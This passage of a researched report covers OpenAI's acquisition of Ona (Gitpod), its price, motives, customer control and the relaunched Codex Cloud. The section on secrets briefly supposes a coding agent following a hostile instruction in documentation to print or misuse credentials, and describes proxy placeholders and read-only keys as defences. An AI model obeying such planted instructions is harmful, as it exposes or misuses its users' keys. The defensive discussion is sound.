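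Merger-control notices are a third possible source for the price. On 29 June, the Australian regulator asked for comments on the deal by 3 July, but MLex gave no price in its summary. The regulator had done the same for another OpenAI purchase in May, so the review was not a sign of special concern about Ona. No Australian decision on Ona has come to light, but Ona says the deal closed in August, so the regulator presumably did not block it.

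Germany and Austria require companies to report certain deals worth more than 400 million and 200 million euros, respectively, if the company being bought does substantial business there. A notice in either country would reveal more about the price. No such notice is known for Ona, but this is only weak evidence that the price was below those thresholds, because a notice can exist without attracting attention. Merger filings in the United States are confidential.

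Curry (2026), in *OpenAI Acquires Ona to Make Codex Safer for Enterprise Developers*, wrote for the technology site eWeek that the deal "appears to be a small acquisition". Curry offered no evidence for this guess, but it may be right, since almost any purchase is small for a company worth $852 billion. OpenAI's other deals give little indication of the price. It paid about $60 million for Torch, a health-technology company, and more than $6 billion for io, the hardware start-up of the designer Jony Ive, according to Quartz. Ona's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer (2026), confirmed its role and named the lawyers involved but did not disclose the price.

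The price also matters to the employees Landgraf laid off in 2023, who had ten years to use their share options. Investors in start-ups usually have the right to recover their money before ordinary shareholders receive anything, and Gitpod's investors had put in $41 million. The options were probably worth something if OpenAI paid many times that amount, but they may have been worth nothing if it paid only about $41 million.

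### Mistakes in the June coverage

OpenAI did not own Ona at any point in June, though some reports treated the sale as complete. On 30 June, Gunderson Dettmer still described the closing as a future event, and the Australian regulator was still accepting comments. gentic.news' *OpenAI Buys Ona to Give Codex Multi-Day Autonomous Coding* stated that OpenAI had "acquired" Ona. The site labels the article as AI-generated and gives a single source, The Decoder's *OpenAI buys Ona to push Codex toward long-running, autonomous coding tasks*, which had correctly reported that regulators still had to approve the deal. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI "just bought the plumbing", although it also mentioned the pending approval.

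Bowden, writing for the technology-jobs site Built In, wrongly reported that the companies would remain separate after the transaction. OpenAI had said only that they would remain separate until the deal closed.

Ona's customers mainly used its environments for real work on their own software. Curry mistakenly described Ona as an isolated environment for testing coding agents, though a company could use it for that too.

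### Why OpenAI wanted Ona

OpenAI began its case by saying that more than 5 million people used Codex each week, "up 400%" from earlier in the year, which implies a starting figure of about a million. The count had been 3 million in April, according to Quartz, and 4 million in mid-May, according to Curry, so Codex was gaining roughly a million weekly users a month.

Curry also cited a report in The Information, a technology news site, that usage was growing by 5 per cent a day. The number of weekly users couldn't have grown that fast for long, because it would have doubled every two weeks. From mid-May to early June it grew by about 1 per cent a day. The higher figure may refer to the amount of work people gave Codex, or to a few unusually busy days.

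About one in five Codex users was a "knowledge worker", someone who used it mainly for tasks other than programming, such as reports, analysis or sales. Quartz reported that this group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers. This helps explain why OpenAI presented Ona, a company that made programming environments, as useful for office work in general.

OpenAI also cited tasks that last hours or days as a reason for the deal, but it did not say what share of Codex's work they made up or how it measured their value. The user count shows neither, because it counts someone who asks for one small correction a week the same as someone who keeps ten agents busy overnight. Codex Cloud could already run long tasks, so they alone don't explain why OpenAI needed Ona.

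Control over the machines that agents run on better explains the purchase. OpenAI wrote that organisations should be able to decide where agents run, what they can access, how far their credentials reach, how their activity is logged and how their work is reviewed. Landgraf wrote that large companies insist on this because "the cost of being wrong is high", and that outsiders mistake their care for slowness. A faulty change can interrupt a customer's business or expose private data.

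The web shop from the earlier sections, now large enough to have its own AWS account, might set these rules for an agent:

- It runs only in the shop's private network in Frankfurt.
- It can use a test database with invented orders, but not the real one.
- Its credential for the package store expires after an hour.
- The shop keeps a record of every command.
- A colleague has to approve the pull request before anything reaches the main code.

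Codex Cloud could meet some of these demands but not the first, because it ran on machines that OpenAI managed. Ona had been running environments in customers' accounts for years. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Ona says its software also blocks connections to servers that may be malicious, which makes it harder for a misled agent to send data out. OpenAI could have built all this itself, but buying Ona also gave it a team that had already dealt with banks' security departments. The two companies also had "multiple shared customers", whom OpenAI did not name.

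Tech Times noted that an agent working alone for hours can drift from its task, repeat itself or run up costs. Ona's technology does not fully solve these problems. A good environment limits the damage and lets a person see what happened, but whether the agent stays on task depends mostly on the model and the program that directs it.

### What customer-controlled execution leaves with OpenAI

Under customer-controlled execution, the agent's commands run on the customer's machines, while OpenAI still runs the model and orchestration. OpenAI did not publish a technical design in June, so the following example is based on Ona's existing system and how coding agents generally work.

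Suppose a developer at the web shop asks Codex to replace an outdated payment library. OpenAI's service receives the request and tells the runner in the shop's AWS account to create an environment containing the code, a test database and a limited credential. The model first outputs a command that searches the code for the old library. The command runs on the shop's machine, but the result, including some lines of the shop's code, goes to OpenAI's servers as the model's next input. The model then outputs a request to open one of the files, and that file's contents go to OpenAI too. A long task can involve hundreds of these exchanges.

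| Part of the work | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| The machine, its disk and its network | The shop |
| The full repository and the databases | The shop |
| Passwords and keys, and what they open | The shop |
| The choice of models, and when to retire one | OpenAI |
| The price of using the model | OpenAI |
| The service that assigns and tracks tasks | OpenAI |

The shop can end the agent's access to its systems at any time by stopping the machine, but it can't take back what the model has already read. If a failed test prints a customer's address, the address goes to OpenAI with the rest of the error message. OpenAI's contract with the shop determines what it may store and for how long. The Next Web wrote that "the customer keeps the data", which is true of the stored originals but not of everything the agent reads. OpenAI was more careful, promising customers "greater control" over their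 data.

The arrangement also leaves the shop dependent on OpenAI's service. If the service fails or OpenAI suspends the account, the shop keeps its machines and code but has no agent to use them, though its engineers could finish the job by hand.

Some of Ona's customers, such as Kingland, already kept more control by using Claude through their own AWS accounts. OpenAI did not say in June whether Codex customers would have a similar option.

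### Anthropic, the share listing and OpenAI's other purchases

OpenAI was also trying to catch up with Anthropic. Claude Code had a reputation as the leader for long coding tasks, according to The Decoder, and both companies wanted large organisations as customers. By November, businesses provided most of OpenAI's revenue, Brockman told the conference that Kitson covered. A version of Codex that a bank's security department would approve could therefore help OpenAI impress investors. Anthropic had filed for its own listing only days before OpenAI. The Spanish website TIC's en la Web argued in *OpenAI compra Ona* (2026) that it was no coincidence that OpenAI announced the purchase so soon after filing. The listing may well have influenced the decision to buy, but the three days between the filing and the announcement are poor evidence of it, because OpenAI and Ona must have been negotiating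 before OpenAI filed.

Before agreeing to buy Ona, OpenAI had announced deals for Torch in January, the security company Promptfoo and Astral in March, and Hiro Finance in April. In May the Australian competition regulator was reviewing OpenAI's bid for Tomoro, a British consultancy that helps companies use AI, according to MLex's *OpenAI's bid for Tomoro AI under review by Australian competition watchdog* (2026). Slaughter and May, OpenAI's lawyers in that deal, reported that Tomoro brought about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Several of these purchases complement each other. Astral's tool uv installs the libraries a Python project needs, Ona supplies the machine to install them on, and Tomoro's engineers can help a company connect the result to its own systems.

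### Dependence, model choice and the loss of a European company

TIC's en la Web published the most detailed criticism the day after the announcement, in an opinion piece signed only "Editor WP-CLI". The piece accepted that agents that stop when a laptop closes are a nuisance, but argued that OpenAI was selling customers control while having an interest in never letting them leave its orchestration. It said that the more a customer adapts its environments to Codex, the more expensive it becomes to move, because its workflows, credentials and days of accumulated context are tied to one supplier. The customer also pays for the machine that keeps the agent running, on top of the model.

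This is partly right, because OpenAI's promise of control over infrastructure and security does not address how hard it would be to leave. The environments themselves are fairly easy to move, since a customer's Dev Container files follow an open standard, its code is in Git, and the machines and keys are already in its own cloud account. Its automations, saved instructions and the history of what its agents have done would be harder to move. A company that worries about this can keep its instructions in ordinary files in the repository, where another vendor's agent can read them.

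The author also doubted that small businesses would gain much control, because the owner of a small online shop was unlikely to set up a private cloud for agents and would just click "accept" and trust OpenAI's sandbox. That seems a fair prediction for many of the knowledge workers who use Codex. Ona's technology might give them a better service on OpenAI's machines, but control over where the agent runs is useful mainly to organisations that already manage a cloud account.

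The author also complained that companies had chosen Gitpod as an independent tool and would now have a supplier that competed with almost everybody else. The author expected exclusive integrations, or Codex features that worked well only with Ona. Ona's environments had been neutral, since customers could run other companies' agents in them, but its own agent had not, so customers who used only that agent had less choice to lose than the author suggested.

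The companies said little to reassure customers. Ona's existing commitments covered the time until the closing, and neither company promised to support rival models or agents after that. Anthropic also had little reason to keep supplying a product that OpenAI owned.

The Next Web discussed the European side of the deal under the heading "A European startup, absorbed", but did not say what harm it expected. One possible harm is that European banks and public bodies that want to rely less on American technology would have one fewer supplier.

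But Ona had never offered them full independence. The company OpenAI bought was Gitpod, Inc., and American investors had led its two largest funding rounds. Its environments ran mainly on Amazon's cloud, and its agent used an American model. Landgraf responded to regrets about the sale by saying that Ona could not have reached OpenAI's scale alone. Neither he nor OpenAI said whether Ona's jobs in Germany would stay there.

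## August to December 2026: the deal closes and Ona becomes part of Codex

OpenAI's purchase of Ona closed on 10 August 2026, 60 days after the announcement. The date comes from Ona, which by 21 October had added a line about the closing to its June post. OpenAI does not seem to have announced the closing, and no regulator's approval has come to light, although the sale depended on approvals. The date is consistent with OpenAI's recruiting for the "Ona team at OpenAI", which had begun by 3 September with a job advertisement titled *Product Engineer, Ona*. Neither company seems to have published further news of the sale between October and early December.

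### What customers could still buy

Ona kept selling its product under its own name. In October its website had a "Part of OpenAI" label at the top, and customers could still sign in or contact the sales team. By the end of November Ona had updated its documentation to cover GPT-6.1 Sol, a model OpenAI had announced on 29 September.

The agent had changed, though, because Ona had built its own on Claude and Anthropic announced in August that it would withdraw access. Ona now offered Codex Agent, which runs Codex's harness inside an Ona environment. To use it, a developer starts an environment, opens the conversation menu, chooses Codex and describes the task. The agent then works much as the old one did, and it can still use MCP connections and the AGENTS.md file. Teams could therefore keep the conventions they had written for Claude, though some instructions might need changes to suit a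 different model.

Small customers lost more than large ones. By the end of November, starting a new Codex session in Ona's dashboard required the Enterprise plan. Customers on the Core plan kept access to what they already had, and Ona left the rules for its API and command line unchanged. A customer who moved from Gitpod Classic to Core in October 2025 could therefore, about a year later, lose the simplest way to give an agent a new task. As Ona worded it, the restriction covers agents, not environments where people work by themselves.

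It is less clear what existing customers can count on. In June, Ona promised support only until the deal closed, and it does not seem to have published a promise for the period after. Large customers have contracts with their own terms and end dates, which are not public. Whether they can renew probably depends on how soon OpenAI builds the same functions into Codex.

### From Claude to OpenAI's models

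Codex Agent's menu offers three newer OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the default is still GPT-5.6 Sol. Administrators can forbid any of the three, limit how much reasoning the models do, and control a faster mode that costs twice as much with GPT-6.1 Sol. An environment kept for weeks may not run the newest model, because Ona doesn't update the agent inside an existing environment.

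Enterprise customers arrange their own access to the models by connecting their runner to a provider they have set up, such as Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI had left this open in June. A customer like Kingland, which had used Claude through Bedrock, can now use an OpenAI model the same way. The code that the agent reads would then presumably go to Amazon's service rather than OpenAI's.

Customers who preferred Claude had fewer options. Ona lists only OpenAI's models for Codex Agent. It had told customers that they could run other coding agents in its environments, including Claude Code, so a company with its own Anthropic account may still be able to use Claude that way. It probably wouldn't have the conversation menu or the administrators' controls over models, which Ona built for Codex.

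Before the deal, Ona's agent also depended on a single model supplier, but Ona was free to switch if a better model appeared. OpenAI now both supplies the model and owns Ona.

### What OpenAI was hiring the Ona team to build

The new engineers would join the Codex division in San Francisco or London, for $255,000 to $445,000 plus shares. The advertisement does not mention Kiel or anywhere else in Germany, but Ona's existing staff may well have stayed where they were.

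OpenAI wanted people to use Go, a programming language common in cloud software, to write services that create cloud environments and run agents "in customer infrastructure". It described the team's purpose as building "the software factory for the enterprise", close to the wording on Ona's sales page in June, so the team was still working on what Ona had sold before the deal. Its engineers would deal directly with customers.

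Much of the job concerns long-running tasks. OpenAI listed four problems to solve: durable state, retries, cancellation and recovery. Suppose an agent has spent six hours replacing the web shop's payment library when its machine fails. The service can continue on another machine if it has saved the files and a record of the finished steps. Otherwise the agent has to start over, and the shop has to pay for the same work again.

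A service can safely retry a search through the code after a failure, because searching changes nothing. But if the machine failed just after the agent sent a test refund to the payment company, the service may have no record of whether the refund went through, and repeating the command could send it twice. Cancelling a task also requires more than stopping the model, since commands the model started may still be running with valid credentials.

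Other new engineers would work on security products that help customers investigate flaws, review the changes agents make and check that the fixes work. This work resembles Codex Security Cloud, which scans repositories continuously and prepares tested fixes. OpenAI launched it at the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's developer conference. The advertisement does not mention that product, so the team's involvement in it is a guess.

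OpenAI listed Kubernetes among the specialities it would welcome, nearly two years after Gitpod's engineers explained why they were leaving it. The list also includes networking, identity systems and sandboxing, and OpenAI did not expect anyone to know them all, so the mention of Kubernetes is poor evidence of a return to the old design. Many customers run Kubernetes themselves, and an agent may have to work with it.

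### The September relaunch of Codex Cloud

OpenAI presented a new version of Codex Cloud on 29 September at DevDay, its developer conference. The website RuntimeWire had found an unreleased version in the desktop app earlier that month. Altman spoke at Fort Mason in San Francisco, according to Scribner's *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (2026). OpenAI counted more than 20 major announcements in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). A week after the conference, OpenAI was still gradually extending the new Codex Cloud to paid ChatGPT accounts, according to Tailscale, which sells software for private networks.

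"You can finally close your laptop now," VeitB wrote on OpenAI's forum the next day, though the old Codex Cloud had not needed the user's laptop either. Users could now prepare an environment once and reuse it, and the web and mobile versions looked and worked like the desktop app. 凤凰网 reported that a task begun on a phone could continue in a browser and then on a desktop computer.

Moving between local and cloud work was less smooth. One of the first replies on the forum asked OpenAI to connect the command-line tool directly with the cloud and the phone app, so users would not have to hand tasks over between them.

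### Preparing an environment once

CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026) summarises OpenAI's documentation on the set-up. A person used to write the configuration. Codex now does much of that work, but it first has to understand the project, such as the web shop.

A developer creates an environment in the app and selects the shop's GitHub repository. Codex inspects the project and works out that it needs Node.js 20, a set of libraries and PostgreSQL. It installs them and tests the result. If the installation fails because one library comes from the company's private package store, the developer supplies the missing access and Codex tries again. Once everything works, the developer reads Codex's report, checks the files it has prepared and publishes the environment.

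The environment has two sets of instructions. An install script uses ordinary commands to fetch the libraries. Codex follows a "start skill" to start the database and web server and check that they are ready. Tests at this stage show only that the project runs, not that any change Codex makes later is correct.

Every new task then begins with its own copy of the prepared files, which is the idea behind the prebuilds Gitpod introduced in 2019. Codex Cloud can also fetch newer code in the background without downloading all the libraries again. Each task keeps its own files afterwards, including installed tools and edits not yet saved to Git.

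As a result, if the shop's developer moves the environment to a newer version of Node.js and republishes it, new tasks use the new version, but a task that began the day before stays on the old one. Two agents working on the same shop can then get different test results. The user can avoid this by finishing or abandoning old tasks before changing the environment. OpenAI also recommends committing important work to Git, because a task's saved files are no substitute for it.

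A developer can share a published environment with colleagues, who can start their own tasks from it but can't edit it or see the developer's tasks. They may be able to see its configuration, so CodeReport Global advises checking the prepared files and any shared credentials first.

### Secrets and network access

The old Codex Cloud removed secrets before the agent started, so the agent could not fetch another private library halfway through a task. The new version has a "network secret" for this case. Programs in the environment get only a placeholder. When one of them sends a request to a permitted website, a proxy (a server that passes on network traffic) replaces the placeholder with the real key.

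The installation program sends the shop's package store a request containing the placeholder, the proxy inserts the key, and the store delivers the library. If the agent follows a hostile instruction in some documentation to print its credentials, it can print only the placeholder. An ordinary environment variable doesn't protect the key this way, because programs receive its real value.

The agent can still misuse a key it can't see. If the key also allows publishing packages, a misled agent could publish a faulty one, and the proxy would insert the key as usual. The shop should therefore create a read-only key. The method works only for encrypted web traffic on the standard port, so it does not protect a database password.

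Customers can limit which websites an environment can reach. CodeReport Global suggests that they start with a preset for the usual package sources, or with their own list, and add other sites as needed. Administrators can set stricter limits for the whole company.

### Reaching a private network from outside

Codex Cloud can now connect to the private networks where many companies keep their test systems and internal tools. It does so through Tailscale's virtual private network (VPN), software that lets distant machines communicate as if they were on the same local network. Tailscale was the only provider OpenAI supported at launch. Tailscale learned of this after the fact, when one of its engineers asked colleagues whether they had worked with OpenAI on it and found that they had not.

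The customer creates a key in Tailscale and enters it in the environment's settings. Each task's virtual machine joins the network with that key, and Tailscale removes the machine after it goes offline. Under Tailscale's default rules, Codex can reach almost everything on the network. Tailscale recommends labelling the agents' machines and writing rules for that label, so that the machines don't inherit the access of whoever created the key.

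The connection has other limits. Anything other than web traffic must go through a proxy. Nothing on the customer's network can open a connection to the agent's machine, and SSH, the usual tool for remote logins, doesn't work. For the web shop, reading from an internal web service is easy, but the test database doesn't use web traffic. The developer would have to route that connection through the proxy or, more simply, run a copy of PostgreSQL with invented orders inside the environment.

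### How much of it came from Ona

The new Codex Cloud does several things that Ona did, and it appeared after Ona's team had joined OpenAI. But neither VeitB nor CodeReport Global mentions Ona, and OpenAI and Ona's team are not known to have credited Ona with the new version.

Codex resembles Ona most closely in set-up, where it now prepares environments much as Ona's own agent did in the Gitpod period. Ona also had saved files and quick starts. However, these are obvious things to want in any cloud environment.

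The launch came 50 days after the closing. The two companies were to stay separate until then, so their engineers should not have been building a product together before August. OpenAI also had its own cloud service, with its own set-up scripts, before it agreed to buy Ona. Experienced engineers can improve a product in 50 days, but that is a short time to replace its foundations.

The design also differs from Ona's. Ona put the machine inside the customer's network, where it needed no VPN, and described environments with open Dev Container files. The accounts of Codex Cloud instead describe an install script and a start skill. More likely, OpenAI had most of the new version under way, and Ona's people contributed to parts of it, if any. OpenAI's advertisement suggests that Ona's people worked mainly in customers' own infrastructure.

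### Promise and delivery

By the end of November, OpenAI had delivered, in either Codex or Ona, most of what it promised in June, but customers who wanted all of it still had to buy Ona.

| Promised in June | New Codex Cloud | Codex Agent in Ona |
|---|---|---|
| Work continues with the laptop closed | Yes | Yes |
| Users can follow and redirect it from another device | Yes, including a phone | Yes, including a phone |
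| The environment keeps its state | Yes, separately for each task | Yes, until the user or a timer deletes it |
| Agents run in the customer's own cloud | No such option described | Yes, on AWS or Google Cloud |
| The customer limits what agents can reach | Permitted websites, network secrets, VPN rules | The customer's own network and keys, plus Ona's guardrails |

The fourth row shows the main reason for the deal. The VPN lets an agent in Codex Cloud use a company's internal systems, but it does not move the agent's machine into the company's account, so a copy of the code and whatever the agent fetches are still on an outside machine. The web shop that wanted its agent to run only in its private network in Frankfurt could not do that with Codex Cloud as OpenAI launched it.

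The shop could meet the rule with Ona. An administrator installs a runner in the shop's AWS account in Frankfurt and connects it to an OpenAI model, and developers then start Codex from Ona's menu. They can also set a goal and let the agent work until it reaches that goal. Ona turns this feature on by default, but administrators can forbid it. A shop that pays for both the machine and the model may want to forbid it, because a badly chosen goal can keep an agent running for a long time.

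Codex Agent was a smaller step than it may appear, because Ona's customers could already run Codex's command-line tool in environments in their own cloud before the sale. The new parts were a menu, central controls and the use of Codex in automations, all of which matter to a company with hundreds of developers.

At DevDay, OpenAI and Amazon also introduced Bedrock Managed Agents. 凤凰网 listed it with the Agents API, OpenAI's service for companies that build agents into their own software. Judging by its name, Bedrock Managed Agents may become another way to run OpenAI's agents on Amazon's cloud without buying Ona. Companies that keep their systems on Microsoft's Azure had less choice, because Ona's Codex Agent did not run there in November. OpenAI did, however, list Azure experience as an advantage for applicants to the Ona team.
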